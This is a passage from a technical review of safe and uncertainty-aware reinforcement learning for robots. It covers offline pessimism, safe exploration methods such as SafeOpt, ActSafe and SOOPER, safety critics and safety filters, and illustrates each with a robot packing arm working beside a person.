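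Designers can set the threshold from the logs, but even a high percentile can be very strict. If 1% of logged steps exceed the limit and the steps are independent, a replay of the logged behaviour has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. With a limit at the 90th percentile, it has a 35% chance of lasting ten steps. This helps to explain why Ni and colleagues' scores collapsed when they lowered the limit. A better method is to replay whole held-out deliveries and choose the lowest threshold that lets, say, 95% of them finish.

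If the threshold is too low, most practice runs end within a few steps. If it is too high, it almost never ends a run, and the model's errors will be much larger on the new policy's supervised deliveries than on the logs.

### Staying close to the data

Engineers can also limit how far the policy's behaviour departs from the logs, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

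expected return − λ × KL(new policy's trajectories, logged trajectories)

Both policies face the same physics, so the physics cancels and only the action probabilities remain. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

(how often the logs contain it in that state) × exp(Q/λ)

where Q is the estimated value of taking the action and continuing well. Suppose the logs use method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, with values of 1.0 and 1.6. With λ at 10, the new policy chooses B about 11% of the time. This rises to 17% with λ at 1 and 98% with λ at 0.1. A third method that never appears in the logs gets a probability of zero at every λ, however high its estimated value. In practice, a network has to estimate the logged probabilities, and it may give a small probability to actions that nobody took.

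This limit measures how unusual an action is, not how little is known about it. If B made up 1% of the logs, always choosing it would count the same against the limit whether the logs contained ten examples of it or ten thousand. The limit also treats a dangerous habit as normal if it is common in the logs.

Small divergences also add up over a delivery, so 0.0002 per step comes to 0.02 over 100 steps. If the logged policy hits something in 1 delivery in 1,000, a policy with a total divergence of 0.02 from it could still hit something in about 1 in 80. That ceiling holds even if every learned model is wrong, but engineers would need a very tight limit on divergence to make it reassuring.

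Staying close to the data works well when the logs cover a narrow range of fairly good behaviour. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, BRAC, which penalises divergence from the logged policy, scored 81.3 on data from a partly trained Walker2d policy, while MOPO scored 17.8. On the jumping task, which required behaviour outside the logs, two versions of BRAC scored 871 and 1,070, both below the best logged run.

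A policy that stays close to the logs is also easier to evaluate without running it. If the logged choices were partly random with known probabilities, engineers can reweight the recorded deliveries, as in the refugee studies, and compare several values of λ. The estimated return barely differs from the logged one when λ is too high, but when λ is too low, a few deliveries carry nearly all the weight and make the estimate useless.

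#### Checking whole stretches of movement

A practice run can drift away from the logged data even if every step looks normal. For example, a model's predictions might move a box a millimetre further from the gripper at each step, which is within the model's usual error, until the box is floating 5 cm away. Kim and Sreenath therefore check short stretches of movement. A network turns the most recent steps into a list of numbers, and the method measures the average distance between this list and those for the most similar stretches in the logs. If the distance is above a threshold, the method discards the latest step and ends the run.

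They set the threshold from the logs alone, by measuring how far each logged stretch is from its nearest neighbours among the other stretches and taking a percentile of those distances. This requires no trials, but someone still has to pick the percentile. In their experiments, the method kept 55% to 70% of the generated steps, and accepted runs lasted about four to six steps on average.

On HalfCheetah, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's error, compared with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement. The comparison is less decisive than it looks because Kim and Sreenath averaged over many runs and compared the averages at each step, and both the distance and the error grow as a run gets longer. A step counter might also have correlated well with the error, so it would have been a useful control.

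The training results are better evidence. Using 100 of the 1,000 recorded episodes, the method raised HalfCheetah's score from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 reached with all the data. On all three robots tested, it also beat runs of fixed length and runs cut off by ensemble disagreement.

### Pessimism about the policy's own parameters

The methods so far limit where the policy goes or which predictions it learns from. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how the policy learns from each batch of experience. It is for agents that learn by live interaction. The experiments used simulation, but the update rule does not require a model of the environment.

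A policy network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An ordinary update calculates which small change to them would most improve performance, and makes that change. SHAPO adds a detour:

1. Calculate the direction of improvement at the current parameters.
2. Move a short distance the opposite way, to a slightly worse policy. A number δ limits how much its behaviour may differ, measured by KL divergence.
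3. Calculate the direction of improvement again at the worse policy.
4. Return to the original parameters and apply the new direction there.

Mani and colleagues prove that this amounts to pessimism if the uncertainty about the parameters has a particular bell-shaped distribution. The worse policy is then the most likely one among those at or below a chosen percentile of performance. For the 5th percentile and n independent samples, δ is 1.645²/(2n). The δ that most often worked best, 0.0001, corresponds to about 13,500 samples. The agents took millions of steps, but neighbouring steps are so similar that nobody knows how many independent samples this represents, so Mani and colleagues tune δ directly.

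The detour changes how much the policy learns from rare actions. Consider one action at a distance of a standard deviations from the policy's average, and let ρ = √(2δ). The size of an ordinary update is proportional to a. SHAPO replaces this with:

- (a − ρ) × exp(aρ − ρ²/2) if the action turned out worse than average
- (a + ρ) × exp(−aρ − ρ²/2) if it turned out better

After a bad action, the worse policy in step 2 takes that action more often, so the action gets more weight when SHAPO recalculates the direction. With δ at 0.005, the value Mani and colleagues use to illustrate this, a bad action three standard deviations from the mean gets 30% more weight than usual, and a good one gets 24% less. With δ at 0.0001, the changes are only about 4%. The calculation treats one action in isolation, whereas real updates average over thousands, so it explains why the weights rise or fall better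 than it predicts by how much.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to four existing methods for safe learning and tested each on up to four simulated tasks. It improved safety, task performance or both in every case, and fewer episodes were very unsafe. Training took 100 minutes instead of 85. When they applied a similar detour only to the network that estimates values, safety did not improve and sometimes got worse, so the benefit seems to come from changing the policy's updates. SHAPO had little effect on HalfCheetah, which has no catastrophic failures to avoid.

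In the SHAPO experiments, the older methods kept their published settings while SHAPO's own settings were tuned on top of them, which gives SHAPO some advantage. But SHAPO also helped at every starting value tested for one method's safety penalty, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

SHAPO can give more weight to a rare unsafe action only after the agent has taken it. It does nothing about motions the arm has never tried, so it is not an epistemic boundary. If δ is too small, the learning curves match those of the original method, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Engineers should tune δ in a simulator, where the necessary accidents are harmless.

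### When pessimism is the right rule

The strongest argument for pessimism is a worst-case guarantee. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a good enough planner, MOReL's policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. They also bound how far it falls short of the best policy, and the bound depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown territory. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the part of the bound due to unknown territory is 181 if the best policy enters it after 10 steps, 73 after 100 steps and 1.3 after 500.

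Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from fixed data can do much better than MOReL's guarantee on every problem. Suppose the best policy spends 0.22% of its time, with later steps counting for less, on actions absent from the logs. Even with unlimited data, there is a problem on which every method loses at least 1.2, while MOReL's guarantee allows a loss of up to 43. The paper correctly describes these bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but the range between them is still wide.

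The bound proved for MOReL is also useful only if the model is very accurate. In the same setting, an error of 0.5% in the predicted probabilities makes the bound on the loss about 198, when the worst and best possible returns differ by only 200. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that MOPO and MOReL both assume a known reward function, and proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns the reward. The packing arm needs such a version if its engineers can't write down what makes a handover comfortable.

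Pessimism can be the best choice for the worst case and still do worse on average. Ni and colleagues show this with a choice between two options over 100 rounds. The logs contain only the first option, which gives a reward of 1 half of the time, and nothing is known about the second. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes the first option and earns about 50. Another agent tries the second option ten times and then commits to whichever looks better. If the second option gives the same reward 90% of the time, this agent earns about 90, which is 40 more than the pessimistic agent. If it does so only 10% of the time, the agent earns about 46, which is 4 less.

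This applies only to agents that can keep learning after training and recover from their mistakes, so it does not justify trying an option that might injure the packer.

Ni and colleagues also tested the question on simulated robots by adding penalties of different strengths (λ) to their own method, which normally has none. They divided uncertainty by its average in the dataset, so when λ is 1, a step with average uncertainty loses 1 point of reward.

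| Tasks | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, broader data (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking robots, narrower data (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties made almost no difference on the first group, and large ones lowered scores on all four. The other settings were chosen to work best with λ at 0, which favours that column. The averages also obscure large differences between datasets. On the narrow Hopper dataset described earlier, a penalty nearly doubled the score.

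The best pessimistic competitor had a higher average than Ni and colleagues' method, which uses no penalty, on all four groups of tasks, by 83.6 to 80.1 on the first and by 64.9 to 28.8 on the full set of mazes. Ni and colleagues' method was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets with fairly good behaviour and moderate coverage, 5 of 11 with poor behaviour, and only 3 of 15 with fairly good behaviour but narrow coverage. A factory that logs the same competent routine every day has data closest to that last group, so it has more reason to choose pessimism.

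Engineers can adjust an agent's caution by degrees. Lin and colleagues sample N models and value an action by a weighted average of the k lowest estimates, with more weight on the lower ones. If five models value a motion at 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9, using only the lowest gives 2, while an equal average of all five gives 6.4. They prove that the valuation never falls as k rises, and on average never rises as N rises. Engineers can therefore start with a small k and raise it gradually, but they should keep N fixed, because adding models makes the agent more pessimistic even if the data have not changed. This is the optimiser's curse in reverse, since the lowest estimate tends to fall as the number of models grows.

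Better data can matter more than any of these settings. Kidambi and colleagues used MOReL to train one HalfCheetah policy on each of two datasets of the same size. The policy scored 6,028 when a partly trained policy had collected the data and 2,698 when an untrained one had.

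## Exploring without leaving the region known to be safe

Kidambi and colleagues' two datasets show how much a policy can gain from better data, but a robot arm can't collect better data if it only repeats the motions in its logs. The standard rule for choosing new motions to try is optimism, which is efficient but doesn't account for harm. Methods for safe exploration therefore let the agent be optimistic only among options that have already passed a pessimistic safety check.

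### Why optimism leads agents towards uncertainty

Suppose the arm estimates that method A earns 1.0, give or take 0.1, and that method B earns 0.8, give or take 0.5. An optimistic arm compares the tops of the two ranges, 1.1 for A and 1.3 for B, so it tries B even though A has the higher estimate. If B really earns 1.2, the arm has found a better method. If B earns only 0.6, each trial earns 0.4 less than the estimate for A, but the trials narrow B's range until its top falls below 1.1 and the arm goes back to A.

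Optimistic agents therefore deliberately seek out uncertainty, and doing so reduces it. Ma and Lee use a variant in which epistemic uncertainty replaces part of the reward, and the replaced share falls as the agent gains experience. Over many steps, their bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, so taking a hundred times as many steps cuts the bound on average regret per step to about a tenth.

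All of this assumes that the agent can recover from a bad trial. Ma and Lee's bound makes this assumption because it compares the agent only with the best policy from the state it has reached. If method B jams the gripper for good, the regret is zero from then on, because no policy could do better from that state. An optimistic arm is more likely than a cautious one to jam its gripper, because it favours methods with wide ranges, and the methods it has never tried have the widest.

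### Growing a safe set one test at a time

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system when every setting it tries has to be safe. One of their applications was therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. For the speed of the packing arm, the procedure would go like this:

1. Start at a speed the engineers already trust, such as 1.0 metres per second.
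2. Measure the safety margin there, which is a score that must stay above zero. Suppose it is 0.6.
3. Apply a limit on how steeply the margin can fall. If it cannot fall by more than 2 for each extra metre per second, then every speed up to 0.6/2 = 0.3 higher is safe, and the arm may go up to 1.3.
4. Among the certified speeds, consider those that might turn out to be the best and those that might extend the certified range. Test the one with the most uncertain outcome.
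5. Update the margins and repeat. If the margin at 1.2 turns out to be 0.5, the certified range extends to 1.45.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt works with the low end of a Gaussian process's range instead of the measurement itself.

The certificate depends on the assumed slope being correct. If the margin can fall by 3 for each extra metre per second, only speeds up to 1.2 are guaranteed to be safe. At 1.3, which the procedure has certified, the margin could be −0.3. Measuring more carefully at 1.0 would not expose the mistake, because a measurement at one speed does not reveal the slope.

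SafeOpt's proof also needs an upper limit on how rough the safety function is, as measured by its RKHS norm. This limit sets how wide the Gaussian process's ranges must be. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that too low a limit easily leads to safety violations, while too high a limit can leave the algorithm stuck. For example, suppose the estimated margin is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the range extends two standard deviations each way, its low end is 0.4 and the certified range can grow. If it extends six, its low end is zero and the arm can never leave its starting speed.

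The right limit is usually unknown. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), every earlier implementation of such algorithms known to its authors replaced the proven range with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations. The paper concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice while they depend on the RKHS norm. It favours a variant called LoSBO, which needs only limits on the measurement noise and the slope. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and estimates the norm from data instead.

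That reply is fair when both numbers have to come from data, but engineers can sometimes get a slope from physics. An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v, so below 1.5 m/s, each extra metre per second adds at most 0.3 metres to its stopping distance. Engineers have no such formula for limiting how quickly the packer's reactions change as the arm speeds up.

Even with the right slope, the method can only reach settings connected to the starting point. Suppose the arm is safe below 1.4 m/s and again above 1.7, but shakes dangerously in between. A procedure that tests only certified speeds will never get across, however good the faster range may be. (A later section covers proofs that some exploration cannot be made safe at all.)

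### Optimism about information, pessimism about harm

Berkenkamp (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints at once, so that engineers could tune a real robot without trying unsafe settings. These methods suit controllers with a handful of adjustable parameters, but a neural-network policy may have millions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whole policies using a learned model.

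Their agent keeps a set of plausible models, those the data have not ruled out. It counts a policy as safe only if the policy's expected total cost stays within a limit under the worst of these models. Suppose a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per run. A slow routine whose expected cost ranges from 0.01 to 0.07 across the models is allowed. A faster routine with a range from 0.02 to 0.3 is not, even if its average is only 0.08. If more data narrow that range to between 0.03 and 0.09, the faster routine is allowed too.

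The agent first ignores the task reward for a fixed number of runs. It compares the policies in the safe set by the most epistemic uncertainty each could encounter under any plausible model, and picks the one with the highest value. It then maximises reward within the enlarged safe set.

Ordinary optimism about reward would not reliably enlarge the set of speeds known to be safe. Suppose 1.3 m/s is a poor speed because boxes wobble, while 1.8 m/s would be the best. An arm that pursues only reward has no reason to test 1.3 m/s, so it never gathers the evidence needed to certify faster speeds as safe.

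As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every run during learning stays within the limit and the final policy is close to the best reachable one. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise, a known bound on the RKHS norm and at least one safe policy to start from. The number of exploratory runs it requires grows at least with the sixth power of the run's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

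The limit also applies to expected cost, so with a limit of 0.1, an arm could hit the packer in one run out of ten and still satisfy it. For injuries, engineers would have to set the limit extremely low, and then they would need a very accurate model to certify any policy at all.

In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent modelled the dynamics with Gaussian processes and explored for ten runs. It never violated the safety constraint. A version that planned with the model's average predictions did, and so did an exploration method that ignored the constraint. The safe agent ended with a lower reward than either.

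For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues switched to an ensemble of neural networks. They gave every method 200,000 warm-up steps without penalties for unsafe behaviour, because a network with random starting weights cannot predict what is safe. After the warm-up, their agent broke the constraints much less than the other methods did. But at ten steps per second, this warm-up would take the packing arm about five and a half hours, and the engineers would have to run it with a dummy in the packer's place.

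### Sampled models and trusted policies

Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so practical versions of ActSafe approximate it. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to be safe in every one by some margin. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the truth, the policy is also safe in reality.

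It is difficult to sample a model that is close enough to the truth. In a run of 100 steps with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, one of the sampled models has to be within 0.000001 of the truth everywhere to keep the required margin down to 0.2. Even if a sample had a 5% chance of being that close in each variable, the agent would need about 480,000 samples to be 95% sure of having a good one. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples gave safe policies in practice, which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover so few samples.

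They also require each policy to meet a minimum amount of uncertainty along its path, and otherwise let it maximise reward, instead of setting aside runs for exploration. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the requirement changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent stops exploring, because it has little left to learn from the policies it is allowed to use. On the pendulum task, this method reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five runs of pure exploration.

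*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts from a policy engineers already trust, perhaps a slow one from a simulator, and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the action and then following the trusted policy to the end. For example, if the budget is 1.0 and the cost so far is 0.3, the agent may act when the prediction is 0.5, but the trusted policy takes over when the prediction is 0.8, because the total of 1.1 exceeds the budget.

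Practice runs in the learned model end when the trusted policy would take over, and training credits the agent with a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. This is a sensible addition to the last section's ways of valuing a cut-off. If the trusted policy would earn 20 and the agent could safely earn 30, training pushes the agent to avoid the takeover. If the agent could earn only 15, handing over is the better choice.

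| | ActSafe | Sampling-Based Safe RL | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for acting | Safe under the worst plausible model | Safe in every sampled model | The trusted policy can still finish within budget |
| How it explores | A fixed number of runs devoted to uncertainty | Reward, with a minimum amount of uncertainty | Reward plus a bonus for uncertainty |
| What the proof covers besides safety | Reward of the final policy | Reward of the final policy | Total regret over all runs |
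| Test on a real robot | None | Race car, three repeats | Race car, five repeats |

SOOPER keeps pursuing the task while it explores, so Wendl and colleagues can bound its regret over the whole of learning. The other proofs do not limit how badly an agent can perform the task before it finishes exploring. The safety proof again needs a very large allowance for uncertainty. With four state variables, a discount factor γ of 0.99, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and ranges two standard deviations wide, an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step adds about 6 to the predicted cost. With a cost budget of 1, the trusted policy would therefore stay in control all the time.

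The race cars ran at 60 control steps per second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. SOOPER started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward while staying within the constraint throughout. Vignola and colleagues' car started with recorded real drives. It also improved on its starting policy and stayed safe. A version that applied the constraint only to the average prediction did worse on collisions. These results are the most relevant to the packing arm because the cars learned on real hardware. Still, three and five repeats on one task cannot rule out rare accidents, and there were no people on the course.

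All three methods learn in separate runs, so someone has to put the robot back at the start each time. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its agent follows a plan only if every plausible model predicts that the plan will end in a known safe region, and at least one predicts that it will pass through an informative state. The agent then learns something whether or not it reaches that state. Suppose the model is thought to be accurate to 1 cm per step, and errors do not grow. After five steps, a robot arm should be within 5 cm of its planned position. If it is 12 cm away, the model must have been wrong by more than 1 cm somewhere along the path, and the agent has recorded where that happened.

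### What caution costs

So far, caution has reduced reward, slowed exploration or prevented it altogether. It can also make it harder for an agent to learn safe behaviour. Many methods train a safety critic, a network that estimates the future harm from each action. To avoid underestimating danger, some developers train it to overestimate harm everywhere. But a policy improves by following the slope of these estimates, and if every action looks dangerous, the slope no longer shows which changes would make the policy safer.

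*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Uncertain Safety Critic that overestimates cost mainly where it is uncertain, and most where the predicted cost is also above average. In one navigation task, its error in estimating the slope of the cost map was 83% lower than that of an ordinary safety critic.

They also report about 40% fewer safety violations than DDPG, an agent that has no safety mechanism. This result comes from CarButton1, a task in which a simulated car has to press the right button while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 5.

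| Agent | Cost in training | Reward in training | Success after training | Cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism (DDPG) | 9.50 | 6.20 | 90% | 71.4 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.96 | 5.12 | 50% | 0.0 |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.57 | 5.48 | 70% | 7.9 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.02 | 6.38 | 100% | 15.9 |

The new critic cut cost in training from 9.50 to 6.02, or 37%, but both older critics cut it slightly more. With the new critic, the agent earned more reward and was more reliable, reaching about the same cost without giving up on the task. The ordinary critic's perfect safety record after training is less impressive given that the car pressed the right button in only half its runs. The figures after training come from ten runs each and vary enormously. None of the four agents met the budget in training, and the new critic exceeded it threefold afterwards.

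After each update, the method finds the cases the critic is least certain about and trains the critic on invented costs for them. Each invented cost is an average of the costs of the nearest familiar cases, with closer cases counting more. If the nearest case has a cost of 0 and another twice as far away has a cost of 3, the invented cost is 1. This smooths the estimates but can lower the reported uncertainty without any new evidence, which would worry an engineer who wants an epistemic boundary. A delivery with the packer holding a cardboard tube would probably be assigned the low cost of ordinary deliveries.

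#### Parking at the frontier

Engineers may not want a policy to keep learning during deployment, since each update could change its behaviour in ways they have not tested. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, train a policy offline, freeze it, and have it collect useful data while it works. They want it to visit states of moderate uncertainty, just outside what the training data cover well.

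The obvious approach is to reward the policy for being at the chosen level of uncertainty. But then the agent can go to one such state and stay there, collecting the same observation again and again. Roknilamouki and colleagues call this parking. They reward movement instead:

extra reward = α × (movement towards higher uncertainty) + β × (movement along the frontier)

Here α is positive when uncertainty is below the target and negative when it is above, so the agent receives reward for approaching the frontier from either side. At the frontier, α is zero and β is at its maximum of 1. With a target of 0.5, α is 0.29 for a state with an uncertainty of 0.2 and −0.29 for one with an uncertainty of 0.8. The second term is necessary because uncertainty does not change along the frontier, so the first term gives no reward for moving along it.

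In a simulated two-dimensional world, the resulting policy circled the uncertain region, while a policy rewarded for its position stayed in a small cluster. When Roknilamouki and colleagues added a goal, the agent circled the region first and headed for the goal near the end of its time.

This is only a proof of concept. The experiment uses a formula for the uncertainty, so it avoids all the problems of estimating it. The paper also points out that in more than two dimensions a frontier is a surface with many directions along it, and the agent might repeat a single loop forever. A further problem for the packing arm is that moderate uncertainty does not mean moderate harm. A slightly unfamiliar movement beside the packer's head may be far more dangerous than a completely unfamiliar one at the back of the shelf. The frontier would need to exclude places where a mistake could injure someone.

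### Does a confused agent need to investigate?

In *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, Banerjee and Goan (2026) argue that caution alone can leave an agent stuck in a dangerous kind of confusion. Suppose the packing arm keeps putting boxes down 3 cm too far left. Its camera may have shifted, making it wrong about where things are, or a joint may be slipping, making it wrong about how it moves. Ordinary deliveries fit both explanations. The arm needs to know how it moves to work out its position, and vice versa. Banerjee and Goan call this the Epistemic Trap.

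One proposal is that the agent stop its task and carry out a diagnostic action. A robot arm, for example, could reach for a fixed peg using only its joint readings. If it touches the peg, the joints are fine and the camera is probably at fault. The same proposal includes tightening the safety limits until the agent's confusion is resolved.

Their evidence comes from a simulated two-legged robot that had learned to walk under normal conditions. In the setting they highlight, hiding some of its sensors cut performance by 19%, and changing how its body responded cut it by 27%. Both changes together cut performance by 77%, more than the 46% predicted by adding their separate effects.

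That setting is one of the severe ones. Banerjee and Goan tested 120 configurations, and the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5% of normal performance in only about 13% of them. The share was about 23% when the change involved delayed actions and 9% when it did not. So combined faults usually did about as much damage as expected from the separate results, or less, but sometimes they did far more. Faults should therefore be tested in combination, since separate tests would have missed about sixteen bad cases.

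The experiment is much weaker evidence that confusion caused the collapse. A walking robot either stays up or falls, so two disturbances that it can survive separately may topple it together. To test whether missing knowledge was responsible, experimenters could train a policy that receives the exact delay as an input while its sensors stay hidden. If the extra loss disappeared, not knowing the delay would be a likely cause. If the loss remained, the task might simply be too hard with those faults.

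Banerjee and Goan also introduce a warning signal, κ, which is meant to measure how strongly uncertainty about position and uncertainty about movement depend on each other. They cannot compute this directly, so they add their estimates of the two uncertainties together. But a sum does not measure dependence. Two separate coin tosses have one bit of uncertainty each, so their sum is two bits even though the tosses are independent.

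The position part of κ is calculated from the share of sensors the experimenters hid and the delay they introduced, with an extra amount added when both are present. As expected from this formula, κ averaged 0.50 with both faults, against 0.09 with hidden sensors and 0.33 with delay. A robot with an unexpected fault would not have the values for hidden sensors and delay, but it could still use the other part of κ, which measures errors in predicting movement.

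Banerjee and Goan also did not test the remedy, since the robot in their experiment never carried out a diagnostic action. They note that their prediction networks, which they froze after training, could not have learned from one. As and colleagues provide better evidence for seeking information. Their agent far outperformed one that pursued only reward on tasks where rewards were rare. But that result concerns finding better policies, and it does not establish that an agent with a sudden fault is safer investigating than stopping.

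An action taken to diagnose a problem can itself cause harm, and a confused agent may struggle to judge whether it is safe. If a robot arm's joint is slipping, reaching for a peg could swing the gripper somewhere unexpected. The arm should investigate only with movements that would be harmless under every explanation it is considering, such as a slow reach while the packer is away from the bench. If no such movement exists, it should stop or ask a person for help.

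## Overriding, abstaining or asking for help at run time

A running agent will sometimes reach its epistemic boundary with a decision still to make. A separate program can then override its action, the agent can abstain, or it can ask a person for help. Overriding works only if a good alternative is still available. Abstaining requires that the agent have something harmless to do instead, and asking requires a person who knows the answer and can give it in time. Engineers also have to decide how likely a mistake must be to trigger one of these responses, which depends on how bad the mistake would be.

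### Overriding before it is too late

An arm that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 5 m/s² travels about 22 cm before it stops. If an alarm triggers the brakes only when the arm enters an unfamiliar region, the arm will travel those 22 cm inside it. An override therefore has to begin while the arm is still in a familiar region.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter that does this for robots with cameras. A safety filter is a program that checks every action an agent proposes and replaces the unsafe ones. Theirs relies on a learned model that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list will change after an action. A classifier gives each latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure such as a toppled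 stack of blocks. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the value of a state is

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V(z′) that any action can reach

where z′ is the next state the model predicts. V(z) is the worst margin the robot will meet from now on if it does everything it can to avoid failure, so a negative value means that failure is already unavoidable. The filter lets a proposed action through if it leads to a state whose value is above a small positive number. Otherwise the robot follows a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value.

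All of this depends on the model's predictions. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid two obstacles, but the training data contained no examples of it hitting one of them. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that obstacle, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on such a prediction will allow the crash.

Seo and colleagues therefore treat an unfamiliar transition as a failure in its own right. They replace the margin with

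the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u)

where u is the epistemic uncertainty of the step that led to z, ε is the limit on it, and κ is a scaling factor. Suppose a motion commits the packing arm to a path with predicted margins of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. Its value is 0.4, so an ordinary filter allows it. If the uncertainty at the second step is 0.9, the limit is 0.5 and κ is 1, the margin there becomes −0.4. The new filter rejects the motion at the start, before the arm has gone anywhere unfamiliar.

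They measure u with an ensemble, subtracting the average randomness of the networks' separate predictions from the randomness of their pooled prediction. If every network predicts the same wide range of reaches by the packer, the difference is zero. They set ε by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories. In a test where the car's data contained no failures, the resulting filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 cut that to 43%.

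The measure also has to take account of the action, because a learned model tends to predict familiar-looking states even when it is wrong, as it did with the jumping car. A filter built with a detector given only the predicted state recognised 56% of unsafe states, compared with 87% when the same kind of detector was given the state and the action.

In the harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

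| What the filter treats as failure | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high aleatoric uncertainty | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Known failures and high ensemble disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

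The epistemic and aleatoric filters overrode almost the same share of actions, but the epistemic one had fewer failures and more successes. So its advantage came from intervening at better moments, an explanation that the *SEVI* experiments neither confirmed nor ruled out. The filter in the last row had the lowest failure rate but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Seo and colleagues call that filter's measure "total uncertainty", but it is ordinary ensemble disagreement, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The choice of epistemic measure therefore matters a good deal, as well as the choice between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

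They also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, and the tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with one that accounted only for recorded failures.

A failure rate of 20% is still far too high for work beside a person. Seo and colleagues give no guarantee for the whole system, and they assume the robot starts somewhere safe and familiar and that nothing distracting appears in view. Like other methods based on disagreement, the filter could miss the packer's cardboard tube.

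### Does a filter cost performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run, although the unfinished runs suggest that a filter trades performance for safety. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. They count an action as safe only if the agent can still, with certainty, avoid failure forever afterwards.

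Suppose an agent trains with such a filter switched on. The theorem has three parts:

- The agent never fails, even during training.
- Any learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it.
- If training comes within some distance of the best return possible with the filter on, the finished policy, still running through the filter, comes within the same distance of the best policy that never fails.

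The last part holds because whatever the agent proposes has a safe effect, and every safe action remains available to it. The agent can therefore do anything a safe policy can do, and nothing else.

Engineers have to keep the filter on after training. If the filter always slows the arm near the packer during training, the arm may learn to propose full speed there, because nothing discourages it.

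The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, that the environment and the filter never change, that rewards are bounded and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is very strong here, because anybody who can build a perfect filter already knows exactly which actions are safe. An epistemic boundary isn't a perfect filter, since it blocks some safe motions that nobody has evidence about. If the arm earns 1.0 per step on its usual route and would earn 1.2 on a safe but unfamiliar one, a boundary that never relaxes reduces its discounted reward by 20 when γ is 0.99. The theorem also compares the agent only with policies that never fail, and a policy that risks failure might earn more.

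Oh and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car with two tasks, and trained each method five times. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. The car had no violations with this filter, and its final return matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. On a task that rewarded fast circling inside a wall, training was also quicker, probably because the car wasted less time on crashes. A filter that relied on a learned value function had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods.

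This is good evidence that filtering doesn't have to hold back learning. But the filter with the perfect record needs an accurate simulation and a safe way to stop, and a robot arm holding a heavy box over someone's hand may have neither.

### Abstaining when the choice is unclear

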